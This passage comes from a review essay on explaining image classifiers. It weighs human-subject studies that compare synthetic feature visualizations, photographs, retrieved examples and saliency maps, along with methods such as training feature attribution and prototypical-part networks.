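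Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Removing inert features helps a viewer only if she can still recognise what is left. An orange-red patch with no bird around it may contain nothing inert, but someone who can't tell that it is a robin's breast won't know what to look for in the next photograph. One of Mann's own criteria for an exemplar is that people can find its features in new images. Her ranking therefore depends on whether a maximising image gains more in clarity than it loses in recognisability, and only tests with people can settle that. The argument also assumes that a maximising image shows what the classifier uses on ordinary photographs, and the layer-by-layer check by Geirhos and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this.

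Most of the tests concern units rather than classes, but inert features should cause just as much trouble for units. If these features are the main obstacle, people should predict a unit's behaviour better from synthetic images that maximise its activation than from photographs.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1. In a typical trial, a person saw nine images that strongly activated a unit, nine that produced its lowest activations, and two new photographs. One also activated the unit strongly, the other was among the images that activated it least, and the person had to pick the one with the strong activation. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. The researchers had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised when people did better with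 them than with the synthetic images.

The first experiment had 10 participants, all of whom knew about convolutional networks, and covered 45 units. The second had 23 participants, 13 of whom lacked that background, and covered 80 units. It also included a condition with fewer reference images.

| Reference images | People | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
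| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 10 | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 23 | 91% | 72% |
| One strongest only, second experiment | 23 | 73% | 65% |

Synthetic images helped, since people in the first experiment were close to chance when they saw no reference images, but photographs helped more. When people answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and more often very confident. Experts did no better than lay people, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. An unlucky choice of units doesn't explain it either, because people did only slightly better on units that the researchers had picked for their clear synthetic images. The size of the gap is less certain. With the same arrangement of images, people who saw synthetic ones answered correctly 82% of the time in one experiment and 72% in the other.

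The result for a single reference image is the hardest to reconcile with Mann's view. Someone who sees nine photographs can discount a branch that appears in only three of them, but a single photograph allows no such comparison. Inert features should therefore mislead people most when they see only one photograph, yet people still did better with a photograph than with a synthetic image.

One possible explanation is compatible with her argument. The new photographs came from the same collection as the real reference images, and also from the extremes of the unit's range. Suppose that a unit responds to dogs' eyes and the reference photographs show dogs on sofas. A person can pick the new photograph with a dog, or even the one with a sofa, and be right without suspecting that eyes matter. A synthetic image of eyes gives fewer such clues.

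Borowski and colleagues considered the objection that photographs had an unfair advantage. They replied that explanations are mainly supposed to help people understand how units behave on natural images. This is a good reply for a user who only wants to predict that behavior. It is weaker against Mann's worry that people will pick out the wrong feature, because a person who picks a wrong feature that usually accompanies the right one scores just as well on this test.

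### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test where overall resemblance is much less useful. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit. They covered part of each copy with a plain square, placing it where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. People had to pick the copy that would activate the unit more. Someone who thinks the unit responds to dogs in general can't do this reliably if the two squares cover different parts of the same dog.

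The study involved 323 online participants, and the main analysis used 50 people in each of five groups. One group saw synthetic images, one saw photographs, one saw a mixture, one saw photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, and one saw no reference images. People who saw synthetic images answered about 67% of the questions correctly, the other three groups with reference images scored between 66% and 67%, and the group without them scored 60%. Each person answered 18 main questions, so people who saw reference images got about one more answer right on average.

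Two simple rules that require no knowledge of the unit would have done nearly as well. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered would have scored 63%, and so would always choosing the copy in which the square hid the less varied region.

Synthetic images showed no advantage in this test, although they should have if they separate causes from features that merely accompany them. But photographs no longer did better than synthetic images, as they had in the earlier experiment. A plausible explanation is that part of the photographs' earlier advantage came from overall resemblance, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

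The blurred photographs are a rough test of how much inert features mislead people. They keep the real object but blur most of the scene around it, so they should have helped if the scene was misleading people. They were no better than ordinary photographs. However, the patch that stayed sharp was large enough to contain several features, such as an eye and the fur around it, and blurring the rest doesn't separate them.

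The task may also have been too hard to reveal differences between methods. Two of the researchers who designed it scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants. For most units, people scored close to chance or just above it, whichever images they saw. They did better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, so a test with only such pairs might show differences between the methods more clearly.

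### More networks and less extreme photographs

Both of these studies used only InceptionV1. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) applied the task with two different photographs to nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. People scored around 80% with photographs for every network, and lower with synthetic images for all seven convolutional networks. The other two networks were vision transformers, for which the researchers found no satisfactory way to make synthetic images.

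The researchers tuned the synthetic images separately for each unit, so that every set activated its unit at least as strongly as the photographs that activated it most. Weak activation therefore can't explain people's lower scores with synthetic images. One network was trained to resist adversarial changes, which tends to produce cleaner synthetic images. People did better with its synthetic images than with those of the ordinary version, but photographs still helped far more.

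All these scores came from choices between photographs at the extremes of a unit's activations. For two of the networks, the researchers made the task harder by taking the strong photograph from around the 99th percentile and choosing a weak one that was similarly less extreme. They kept the same reference images. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references, and almost to chance with synthetic images.

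A photograph at the 99th percentile activates a unit more than 99% of photographs do, but roughly 12,800 of ImageNet's about 1.28 million training photographs activate it even more. People had learned something about the photographs that activate a unit most, but much of it did not help them with photographs that activate it even slightly less.

The researchers defend the harder test as fair because the number of photographs tails off smoothly as activation rises, with no separate peak of strong responses. They take this as a sign that the unit responds to the same thing throughout the tail. But the number could also fall smoothly if a unit responded mostly to tennis balls at the highest activations and to tennis courts at slightly lower ones. In that case, part of the drop in accuracy would reflect a real change in what activates the unit, which no set of top images could have shown.

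People also rated their confidence in each answer. Confident answers were more often correct than unconfident ones for almost every network when people saw photographs, but for at most two networks when they saw synthetic images. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has read a synthetic image correctly, which may matter as much in practice as the difference in accuracy.

### Right answers by elimination

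People may have answered some trials of the two-photograph task correctly without knowing what activates the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, give an example in which the weakest reference images show corn. One of the two new photographs also shows corn, so people can rule it out and choose the other even if they don't know what the strong images have in common.

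To measure this effect, they repeated the task for two of the nine networks, replacing the strongest reference images with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking (position 25,000 out of 50,000). These should reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, both significantly above 50%. One group had 62 people and the other had 46.

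Colin and colleagues argue that this means the raw scores of different networks cannot be compared. In the 2023 study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the score people can reach without useful strong images leaves 23 percentage points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead.

The reversal depends on subtraction being the right correction, and there is reason to doubt that it is. A person who recognises the feature has no need of elimination, so elimination can add less to a score that is already high. Suppose that she recognises the feature in a share $k$ of the trials, solves a share $e$ of the remaining trials by elimination, and otherwise guesses. Then

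$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - k)(1 - e).$$

In the control experiment $k$ should be zero, so $e$ is 0.20 for ResNet-50 and about 0.07 for ViT-B/32. Putting these values into the formula with the original scores gives $k$ of about 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 0.569 for ViT-B/32. By this calculation, people understood the two networks about equally well. The formula is only a simple model, but it shows that the control can discredit the original ranking without establishing the reverse ranking.

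Elimination might also have favoured photographs over synthetic images. In the main conditions, the strongest and weakest reference images were either all photographs or all synthetic, and it is probably easier to rule out a photograph of corn by comparing it with other photographs of corn. Three participants in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues said the weakest images had been important to their decisions. But photographs still helped people more than synthetic images in conditions with only the strongest images, where people had no weak images to use for elimination. Elimination may therefore have widened the gap, but it can't fully explain it.

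### Where a unit responds and what it responds to

Colin and colleagues later replaced the choice between two photographs with two open tasks. They studied six vision transformers. Two had been trained on labelled photographs, and four were foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from very large image collections. The units were entries of sparse autoencoders. For each of 559 photographs, they chose the three entries that contributed most to the predicted class, so these units mattered to at least some decisions.

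Every participant saw three kinds of explanation for a unit together: a synthetic image made with MACO, nine top-activating photographs, and a heatmap for each photograph. In the "where" task, participants then clicked on the part of a new photograph that they expected the unit to respond to. In the "what" task, they described the unit in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

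The researchers scored each click against a heatmap made with RISE, the method that hides random parts of an image. A click on the hottest point scored 1, one on the coldest point scored 0, and one on a point of average heat scored 0.5. The median score was 0.86 for ViT-B, the larger of the two ordinary networks, and between 0.71 and 0.80 for the foundation models.

They treat 0.5 as chance, which isn't quite right. If a share $q$ of the photograph is cooler than average, random clicks score $0.75 - 0.5q$ on average, which equals 0.5 only when $q$ is one half. For a unit that responds in a small area, $q$ might be 0.7, and random clicks would average 0.40. The mistake makes people's success with such units look smaller than it was. These units still tended to score higher than others, so the error doesn't undermine the researchers' finding that people understand them better.

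A heatmap is also only an estimate of where the unit responds. When the researchers scored the same clicks against another attribution method, the medians fell by 0.06 to 0.14, though the broad order of the networks stayed the same. Clicking on the main object may often be a good guess even without an explanation, just as the simple rules gave good guesses in the occlusion test. The fairest baseline would be the clicks of people who had seen only the new photograph.

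For the "what" task, the researchers used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to compare each description with the patches of the unit's top photographs where the unit responded most strongly. Descriptions of unrelated units scored 0.19, and the medians for the six networks were between 0.253 and 0.274. The researchers also measured how similar different people's descriptions of a unit were. The foundation models scored below ViT-B on both measures. Neither measure can fully establish that a description is right. If most of the patches show small birds next to a feeder, "a small bird" will match them well, and several people may agree on it, even if the unit responds only to the feeder.

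People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a network's units. Average confidence was highest for DINOv2, at 3.68 out of 5, yet people did worst on that network in the "where" task and agreed least about its units. The descriptions of its units were also the second worst at matching the patches. Across the six networks, confidence had a correlation of about 0.3 with the two measures of description quality. But six networks are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and their average confidence differed by only 0.3 points.

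This is compatible with the 2023 finding about photographs, where Zimmermann and colleagues compared answers about the same network and found that confident answers were more often right. People may be able to tell which of their guesses about a network are better and still be too confident about that network overall.

Everyone in the new tasks saw the synthetic image, the photographs and the heatmaps at once, so it is unclear which of them helped. Researchers could find out by removing one at a time. In the 2021 occlusion test, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images was no better than either alone.

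### Which premises the results affect

The experiments most weaken Mann's inference from fewer inert features to better understanding. People predicted the responses of units in seven convolutional networks better from cluttered photographs than from synthetic images that leave out most of the clutter. The most likely reason is that people struggle to recognise the features in synthetic images and match them to real ones. In interviews after the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, some people said the synthetic images were exhausting to understand or didn't correspond to any concept they knew.

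Mann holds that understanding a class includes being able to judge whether a new image belongs to it. Most images a classifier receives are real, so she can't dismiss these results just because the questions used real photographs.

These results do little to weaken the premise that inert features cause misreading. The two-photograph task hardly tests it, because a person can misread the reference images and still choose correctly. The occlusion test is more relevant, and its results with blurred photographs are slight evidence against the idea that background clutter was the main problem. No result casts doubt on the premise that photographs contain many inert features, or that people need to see what the classifier typically relies on. None of the experiments compared saliency maps alone with the other two kinds of explanation, so they don't show whether saliency maps are too narrow to explain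 a class.

These studies did not measure how many inert features a maximising image contains, so they give no reason to reject that part of the last premise. The other part, that such an image represents a whole class, seems less secure. What people learned about units from synthetic images was almost useless for photographs at the 99th percentile. Class scores may have the same problem, because a photograph that the classifier labels "robin" can have a robin score far below the highest.

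All the direct comparisons with photographs used the method from 2017 or an adjusted form of it. Images from newer methods may be easier to recognise. MACO's images helped people where the older ones did not, and ResNet-50 assigns nearly all of VITAL's images to the intended class. But Fel and colleagues' test of MACO didn't include a group that saw photographs as reference images, so it can't show whether MACO's images help people as much as photographs do.

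The difference between units and classes is the best remaining reason to think her argument could be right. Photographs teach people a lot about a unit because they don't know in advance what it responds to. But people already know what a robin looks like, so nine photographs of robins may only confirm what they believe about the class. If an image generated to maximise the network's robin output contained a bird feeder, it could correct them by suggesting that the network also responds to feeders.

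Ordinary photographs would test this poorly, because people can answer questions about them without any explanation. In a pilot study for MACO, Fel and colleagues placed the squares as in the 2021 occlusion test, but used classes instead of inner units. People who saw no reference images were right 83% of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. To make the task hard enough, the researchers had to move that square onto another object or a different part of the same object.

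A better test would use a classifier with a known fault, such as the ImageNet classifiers that label empty feeders "hummingbird". One group would see photographs that the classifier labels "hummingbird", and another would see images that maximise the hummingbird score. Both groups would then predict how the classifier would label empty feeders and hummingbirds in a forest. If Mann is right, the second group should do better on the empty feeders. If it doesn't, her ranking would fail on the kind of target she proposed it for.

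## Retrieved examples against saliency maps in tests with people

An explanation can help people by teaching them about the model or by helping them do the model's job themselves. Someone who knows that a classifier relies on feeders to identify robins can predict that it will label an empty feeder "robin", even if he has never seen a robin. A birdwatcher can tell whether the classifier has labelled a robin correctly without knowing anything about the classifier. Many experiments that compare retrieved examples with saliency maps measure a mixture of the two kinds of help, and the results depend on the task.

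### Predicting the model's answer

Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked 32 undergraduates to predict how a network would classify a film review (positive or negative) or a person's income (above or below $50,000). The students made each prediction twice, first without explanations and then with them. In the forward test, the items were new to them. In the counterfactual test, they saw the network's output for an item and predicted its output for an edited version. The network misclassified about half of the items in the forward test, so the true answer would have matched its output only about half the time.

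LIME gave each word or attribute a weight. A prototype method showed the stored example most similar to the item. The table shows how much each method changed the students' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Forward test | Counterfactual test | Reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | +9.5 | +3.7 | +1.7 |

(The last two columns divide the same answers by subject instead of by test.)

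Only the gains of 11.3 and 9.5 points are statistically significant, and most of the figures are uncertain by about 9 or 10 points either way, so neither method clearly beat the other. Prototypes may have done better in the counterfactual test because students could look at the explanation while they answered, whereas in the forward test they had to remember what they had learned from 16 explained items.

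The prototypes also usually came with scores for the most important words or attributes, so the explanations were not purely example-based. The network classified every item by its closest prototype, so that example was the reason for the answer. Neighbours retrieved from an ordinary classifier are not necessarily the reason for its answer.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested what saliency maps add to examples. Their 64 participants predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. With each photograph, all participants saw 12 similar training images, including some the network had got wrong. Half also saw saliency maps of those 12 images, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Nobody saw a map of the photograph itself, so the maps couldn't give away the network's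 answer.

People with maps were right 60.7% of the time and people without them 55.1%, a barely significant difference. Both groups did worse than a person who always answered "yes", who would have scored 71% because the network detected the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, four times wrongly. Participants expected the network to be correct in 67% of cases, but it was correct in only 43%. Many of them were probably judging whether the photograph contained a cat rather than whether the network would detect one.

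The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 84% of the features named by people with maps were things a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or a saddle, compared with 55% for people without maps. People with maps mentioned colour and background less often. They had clearly read the maps, but this barely improved their predictions and may have drawn their attention away from properties of the whole image.

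### How people read attributions

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, studied how people get from noticing a feature to predicting a model's answer. They used tabular data with five attributes per item, such as the alcohol and sulphates in a wine. Twenty students thought aloud while predicting the model's answers, and 335 people then did a similar task online. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw how much each attribute mattered, and some saw both this and which answer each attribute favoured.

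Everyone in the first study who saw the directions ended up adding up the bars on each side. This worked well, but it is close to reading off the answer, because attributions of this kind roughly add up to the model's output. The trials without an explanation are a better test of whether people had learned something about the model that they could apply to new items. On those trials, people who had trained with either kind of explanation generally still did better than people who had never seen one, although the details varied between datasets.

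People who saw only the sizes used a wider range of strategies, including some bad ones. One student decided that a wine was "type 1" whenever acidity mattered more than alcohol, without looking at how much of either the wine contained. Rawshan and colleagues suspect that saliency maps without negative values, such as Grad-CAM maps, cause similar trouble, but the study didn't include images.

They also built a model of how people do this. In it, a person remembers earlier items and gives each one the weight

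$$S = e^{-\alpha d}\,(\Delta t)^{-\lambda},$$

where $d$ is its distance from the new item, $\alpha$ is how quickly similarity falls with distance, and $\Delta t$ is the time since the person saw it. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an item from four times as long ago counts half as much. The simulated person favours the answer with the greatest total weight. In one strategy, people who saw only the sizes compared the new item with earlier ones on the attributes with the largest scores, so the explanation told them which features to compare. Depending on the dataset, this strategy was the best match for 18% to 37% of the sessions in which people could see the sizes during the test. When people could see the directions, the best match was always to add up the bars, which requires no comparison with earlier items.

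After Rawshan and colleagues fitted the model to the participants' answers, it reproduced average accuracy in each condition almost perfectly. The evidence that it describes individuals is more mixed. It fitted individual participants' answers more closely than standard machine-learning models did, but for people who saw directions, a small neural network scored better on a measure that penalises extra parameters (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better).

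### Judging whether a label is right

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested how well 320 lay participants could catch a classifier's mistakes. They saw each photograph with the classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Half worked with ImageNet photographs of all kinds and half with photographs of 120 dog breeds.

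One group got no further help. Two groups saw saliency maps, one group's made with Grad-CAM and the other's with extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. Another group saw the three training images of the predicted class whose activations in the network were closest to the photograph's. The last group saw a heatmap from a separate program that marks the most conspicuous object in any picture without using the classifier.

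| Extra help | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous-object heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with nearest neighbours than with Grad-CAM. On dogs, they did significantly worse with either nearest neighbours or extremal perturbation than with no help. Two thirds of the labels in the image set were wrong, many of them because of adversarial changes, so rejecting every label would have scored about 67%, which is higher than any group scored on dogs.

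The ranking for dogs changes if the results are weighted to match ordinary photographs, most of which the classifier labels correctly. Neighbours then come first, with 82.9%, probably because they made people accept more labels, which helps only when most labels are right. This can't fully explain the ImageNet results, because neighbours also raised accuracy there by about 4 points on adversarial photographs, where the right answer was always to reject the label.

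One photograph suggests how retrieved neighbours can help people spot a wrong label. The classifier had labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the neighbours were lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater didn't have. A person who compares them can reject the label without learning anything about the classifier. This works only for people who can see the relevant difference. When the classifier mislabelled a Gordon setter, the neighbours showed a breed so similar that most lay people couldn't tell the two apart.

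The heatmap that ignored the classifier served as a control. It did about as well as Grad-CAM, so there is no sign that people benefited from what Grad-CAM showed about the classifier. The experiment had no such control for neighbours, which would require a group that saw neighbours chosen by an unrelated network. All participants had already seen three random images of the predicted class, so the advantage of neighbours came either from their similarity to the photograph or from seeing more images.

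Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with machine-learning researchers. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.7% and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps averaged 68.0%, but these groups are too small to support strong conclusions.

### Finding a cue that nobody has mentioned

A buyer who doesn't suspect that her robin classifier relies on feeders has a harder task than either of these. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this task with deliberately faulty classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the cue to images it had assigned to other classes made it switch to that class more than 85% of the time.

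In their user study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only one of the two groups was warned that the classifier might be using a cue of this kind. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
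| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw training images ranked by influence functions gave lukewarm ratings to every classifier, sound or faulty. Saliency maps worked slightly better, because people rated the faulty classifier one point lower than the sound ones. But its median rating was still 3 on a five-point scale, which is not a rejection, and such medians are a coarse measure. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty classifier. A concept score measures how strongly a class depends on something the user has named in advance, such as a tag, so it can only reveal a fault that somebody has already thought to test for.

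The main difficulty with maps and training images is that they reveal little unless the user picks a photograph that contains the cue. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps marked the tag well when it was in the photograph, and that influential training images showed the cue when the test photograph did. But maps also often marked the tag when a sound classifier did not use it, and they were poor at revealing the background blur.

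The result may not apply to every method. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations expose unknown cues, and argues that some explanations may be effective. Labellers working with Neuhaus and colleagues found cues nobody had listed beforehand, but they knew they were looking for objects that didn't belong to the class.

### Deciding when to follow the model's advice

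People who use a model for advice need to know when to overrule it. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people guess either incomes or professions, first alone and then with a model's help. The model was a random forest, not a neural network, and it was right on 62.5% of the items chosen for the study. Each person saw LIME weights for half of the items. For the other half, they saw the two most similar training items, each with its true answer and the model's answer.

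| Help | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model with LIME | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Model with examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

People did better with examples than they or the model did alone. Copying the nearest neighbour's true answer would have scored only about 60%, so people must have done more than copy. Chen and colleagues regard their statistics as exploratory because the sample was small.

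The groups differed most when the model was wrong. People then gave the right answer in 16 of 78 cases (21%) with LIME and in 34 of 78 with examples. In 23 of the cases with examples, the display showed that the model had also been wrong about both neighbours, and people were right in 20 of these. In the other 55, they were right only 14 times (25%), little better than with LIME. Two wrong neighbours never appeared when the model was right, so in this test they were a reliable sign of an error. The counts are small and the items differed, but most of the advantage seems to have come from showing people the model's record on similar items. Listing whether the model had been right or wrong on those items, without showing the examples themselves, might have worked nearly as well.

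In other studies, examples did worse than feature-based explanations. Chen and colleagues cite one by Wang and Yin, in which examples were less effective at helping people rely on a model appropriately. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which explanations that marked features of the image in question improved radiologists' accuracy more than prototypes did. The two types also differed in what they explained, because the marked features concerned one image and the prototypes concerned the model in general. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), examples often persuade people to follow a model even when it is wrong. This may depend on whether the display includes the model's past mistakes.

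### Separating knowledge of the model from help with the task

Guo, Ustun and Hullman give a formal reason to expect that explanations of single decisions help people mainly by making information easier to use. In Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, $R$ is the best average result that an ideal decision-maker could achieve with certain information. For an input $X$, a prediction $\hat Y$ and an explanation $Z$ computed from those two,

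$$R_{X \cup \hat Y \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat Y}.$$

The explanation adds nothing for the ideal decision-maker, because she could have worked it out from the information she already had. A real doctor may still benefit if a heatmap makes her notice a shadow on a radiograph that she would have overlooked.

The proof assumes that the decision-maker already knows how often each kind of input goes with each true answer. Real people don't know this, so they can learn something new about the task from a labelled example. Guo and colleagues calculated how much different explanations reveal on their own about a patient's condition. In their chest radiograph data, nearest neighbours revealed more than LIME or SHAP, though far less than the patient's own data. This extra information gives examples an advantage in tests of decision-making that has little to do with understanding the model.

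A good decision is therefore weak evidence that someone understands the model. This also applies to newer formats, such as the simple line drawings in *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026). People interpreted these drawings faster than saliency maps. The drawings also helped lay people diagnose skin lesions, but perhaps by teaching them what the lesions look like.

Three features of these experiments help to separate the two kinds of help:

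- **Items on which the model is wrong.** Hase and Bansal used as many of these as items on which it was right, so knowing the true answer was no use by itself.
- **Explanations that ignore the model.** If a heatmap of conspicuous objects helps as much as Grad-CAM, the help doesn't come from information about the classifier.
- **Questions about both the model and the world.** Researchers could ask one group whether a photograph shows a robin and another whether the classifier will say "robin".

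No study here combines all three for examples and saliency maps. For the robin classifier, researchers could show one group of people neighbours chosen by the classifier and another group neighbours chosen by a network that ignores feeders. The classifier's neighbours would have taught people something about the classifier if both sets helped equally with recognising robins, but only the classifier's set helped people predict its answer for a photo of an empty feeder.

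### What people prefer and how sure they are

In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues showed 455 people pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which was better. For small photographs, people chose retrieved training examples 89.6% of the time when these were offered. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, was the most popular saliency method at 50.8%. People also preferred examples for sound recordings and heartbeat traces, but for short texts they preferred LIME (70.4%) to examples (43.7%).

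Participants in this study didn't have to use the explanations for a task. Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest that people disliked some saliency maps because they marked things people wouldn't consider important, such as the sky around an aeroplane. If the classifier really used the sky, such a map would be the most useful explanation available, but people would still vote against it. People rarely object to nearest neighbours in this way, because a photograph of a similar aeroplane looks like a good reason for the classification, whatever the classifier used.

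In Hase and Bansal's study, students rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a model's answer, but higher ratings didn't reliably go with better predictions of the model's answers. On the income task, they rated prototypes lowest of the five methods. Researchers still rely on such ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave enough information to understand a decision and made them trust it, but these ratings don't show whether the students could have predicted the model's next decision.

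Confidence can also stay the same when performance changes. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' study, people with saliency maps predicted slightly better but were no more confident in their answers. Prinster and colleagues' radiologists were largely unaware that the form of the explanation affected how much they relied on the model, so asking them which form helped most would not have revealed the difference.

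## Methods that mark features across examples

A retrieved photograph of a robin at a feeder doesn't show which part of it mattered, and a saliency map marks part of one photograph without showing how far the result extends to others. Several methods try to show both. The table lists what each would ideally give a user whose robin classifier relies on feeders.

| Method | What the user sees | Cases it covers |
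|---|---|---|
| Training feature attribution | A training photograph with the feeder marked | One test photograph and one training photograph |
| Highlighted cases | Boxes around similar feeders in her photograph and a neighbour | One prediction |
| Prototypical-part network | A stored patch of a feeder that the network compares with every new photograph | All the network's predictions |
| Anchors | A patch with the feeder that is enough for "robin" | Images that contain the patch, with a stated reliability |
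| Counterfactual pair | One photograph with and without the feeder, and both labels | One photograph, unless she repeats the edit on others |
| Concept vector | The share of robin photographs in which "more feeder" raises the score | One class, at one layer |

### Marking the pixels of a training image

Training feature attribution, the method that Bacha and George propose, has two steps. The program first uses grad-cos, the similarity of two images' loss gradients, to find the training images most relevant to a test image. It then calculates how this similarity $S$ would change with each pixel $x_i$ of a training image $x$:

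$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial S(x, x_{\text{test}})}{\partial x_i}$$

The result is a gradient saliency map, but it explains a similarity score instead of a class score, and the program draws it over a training image.

The same training image can therefore have different maps for different test images. For one training photograph of a person and a dog, the map marked the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog. However, an ordinary saliency map of that photograph might also mark different regions for the "person" and "dog" scores. Comparing two test images with the same label, such as a dog's face and a dog seen from behind, would better test whether the map depends on more than the label.

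The method is most useful when the test image lacks the feature that matters. Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training images of sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such sheep, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the animal, because the image had no square. Training feature attribution marked the square in the most influential training images, which showed sheep. Similarly, if the robin classifier failed to recognise a robin in a wood, this method could reveal its reliance on feeders.

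Bacha and George also varied the proportion of dog training images that contained a coloured patch. As the proportion rose, the network relied more on the patch, and more of the strongest marks fell inside it. This is good evidence that the maps track what the network has learned. But the test images were ships with the same patch, so an ordinary saliency map might have found it too. The evidence for cues missing from the test image comes from the sheep example.

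Another check was described as retraining, although it consisted of one extra training step. It used 50 test images, each paired with 20 helpful images. Only some of each helpful image's pixels were kept, and the rest were replaced with an average colour. After one step on the highest-scoring 10% of pixels, the loss on the test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random 10% and 0.218 for the whole image. The highest-scoring pixels kept a clear advantage over random ones when up to 60% of pixels were kept. The network had not trained on the set the helpful images came from, so the result concerns what it would learn next from those pixels, not what it had already learned.

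### Boxes around matching regions

In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) mark a region in both the test image and a training image. Their program finds the region of the test image that contributed most to the label, and retrieves the image's 50 nearest neighbours. It then searches the neighbours for the region with the most similar activations, considering only regions more than a fifth as important as the most important region in their own image. The user sees a box around each of the two regions.

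In one example, a network labelled a photograph of a zebra "fence". Boxes mark blue background and grass in both the zebra photograph and photographs of fences, which suggests that the network had learned to associate this scenery with fences. Without the boxes, a user might have compared the zebra's stripes with the bars of the fence.

Kenny and colleagues present the box in the neighbour as the place where the network learned the feature. The search can't establish this because it measures similarity, not influence. They also tested whether regions of this kind matter in general, by hiding them in the training images and training the network further. With one version of the method, accuracy on bird species fell to 46%, compared with 62% when they hid random regions. On ImageNet the difference was under three percentage points. These tests don't show whether a particular box influenced a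 particular prediction.

They then showed 163 people 24 photographs that a network had labelled wrongly and eight that it had labelled correctly, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 whether each label was correct. Each participant saw half of the wrongly labelled photographs with a plain neighbour, and the other half with boxes on both the photograph and its neighbour. There were two groups of participants, and the photographs that had boxes for one group had none for the other.

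The boxes made a small difference to four ambiguous items in one half of the errors, which people rated 3.04 on average with boxes and 2.83 without. One was a pie decorated with lemons that the network had labelled "lemon", and the box drew attention to the lemon. The researchers chose the ambiguous errors afterwards, based on the ratings, and the difference is significant only in a one-tailed test ($p = 0.036$). They report no such difference for the ambiguous errors in the other half, or for errors that people confidently recognised. Their main comparison can't isolate the effect of the boxes, because it compares boxed items from one half with boxed items from the other, and these are different photographs.

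Higher ratings for wrong labels are not necessarily a bad result, since a person who notices the lemons has a better idea of why the network made the mistake. But nobody in the study had to predict the network's answer to a new image, so the study doesn't show whether the boxes taught people anything they could apply to other images.

### Networks that compare parts

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a classifier that finds matching parts as it computes its answer. With an ordinary classifier, a program has to find them afterwards. ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes for each class. Each prototype is a list of activations from a patch of a training image, which the user can look at.

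For a new image, the network computes activations $z$ at each position on a 7 × 7 grid, and compares them with every prototype $p_j$:

$$g_j = \max_{z}\; \log\frac{\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

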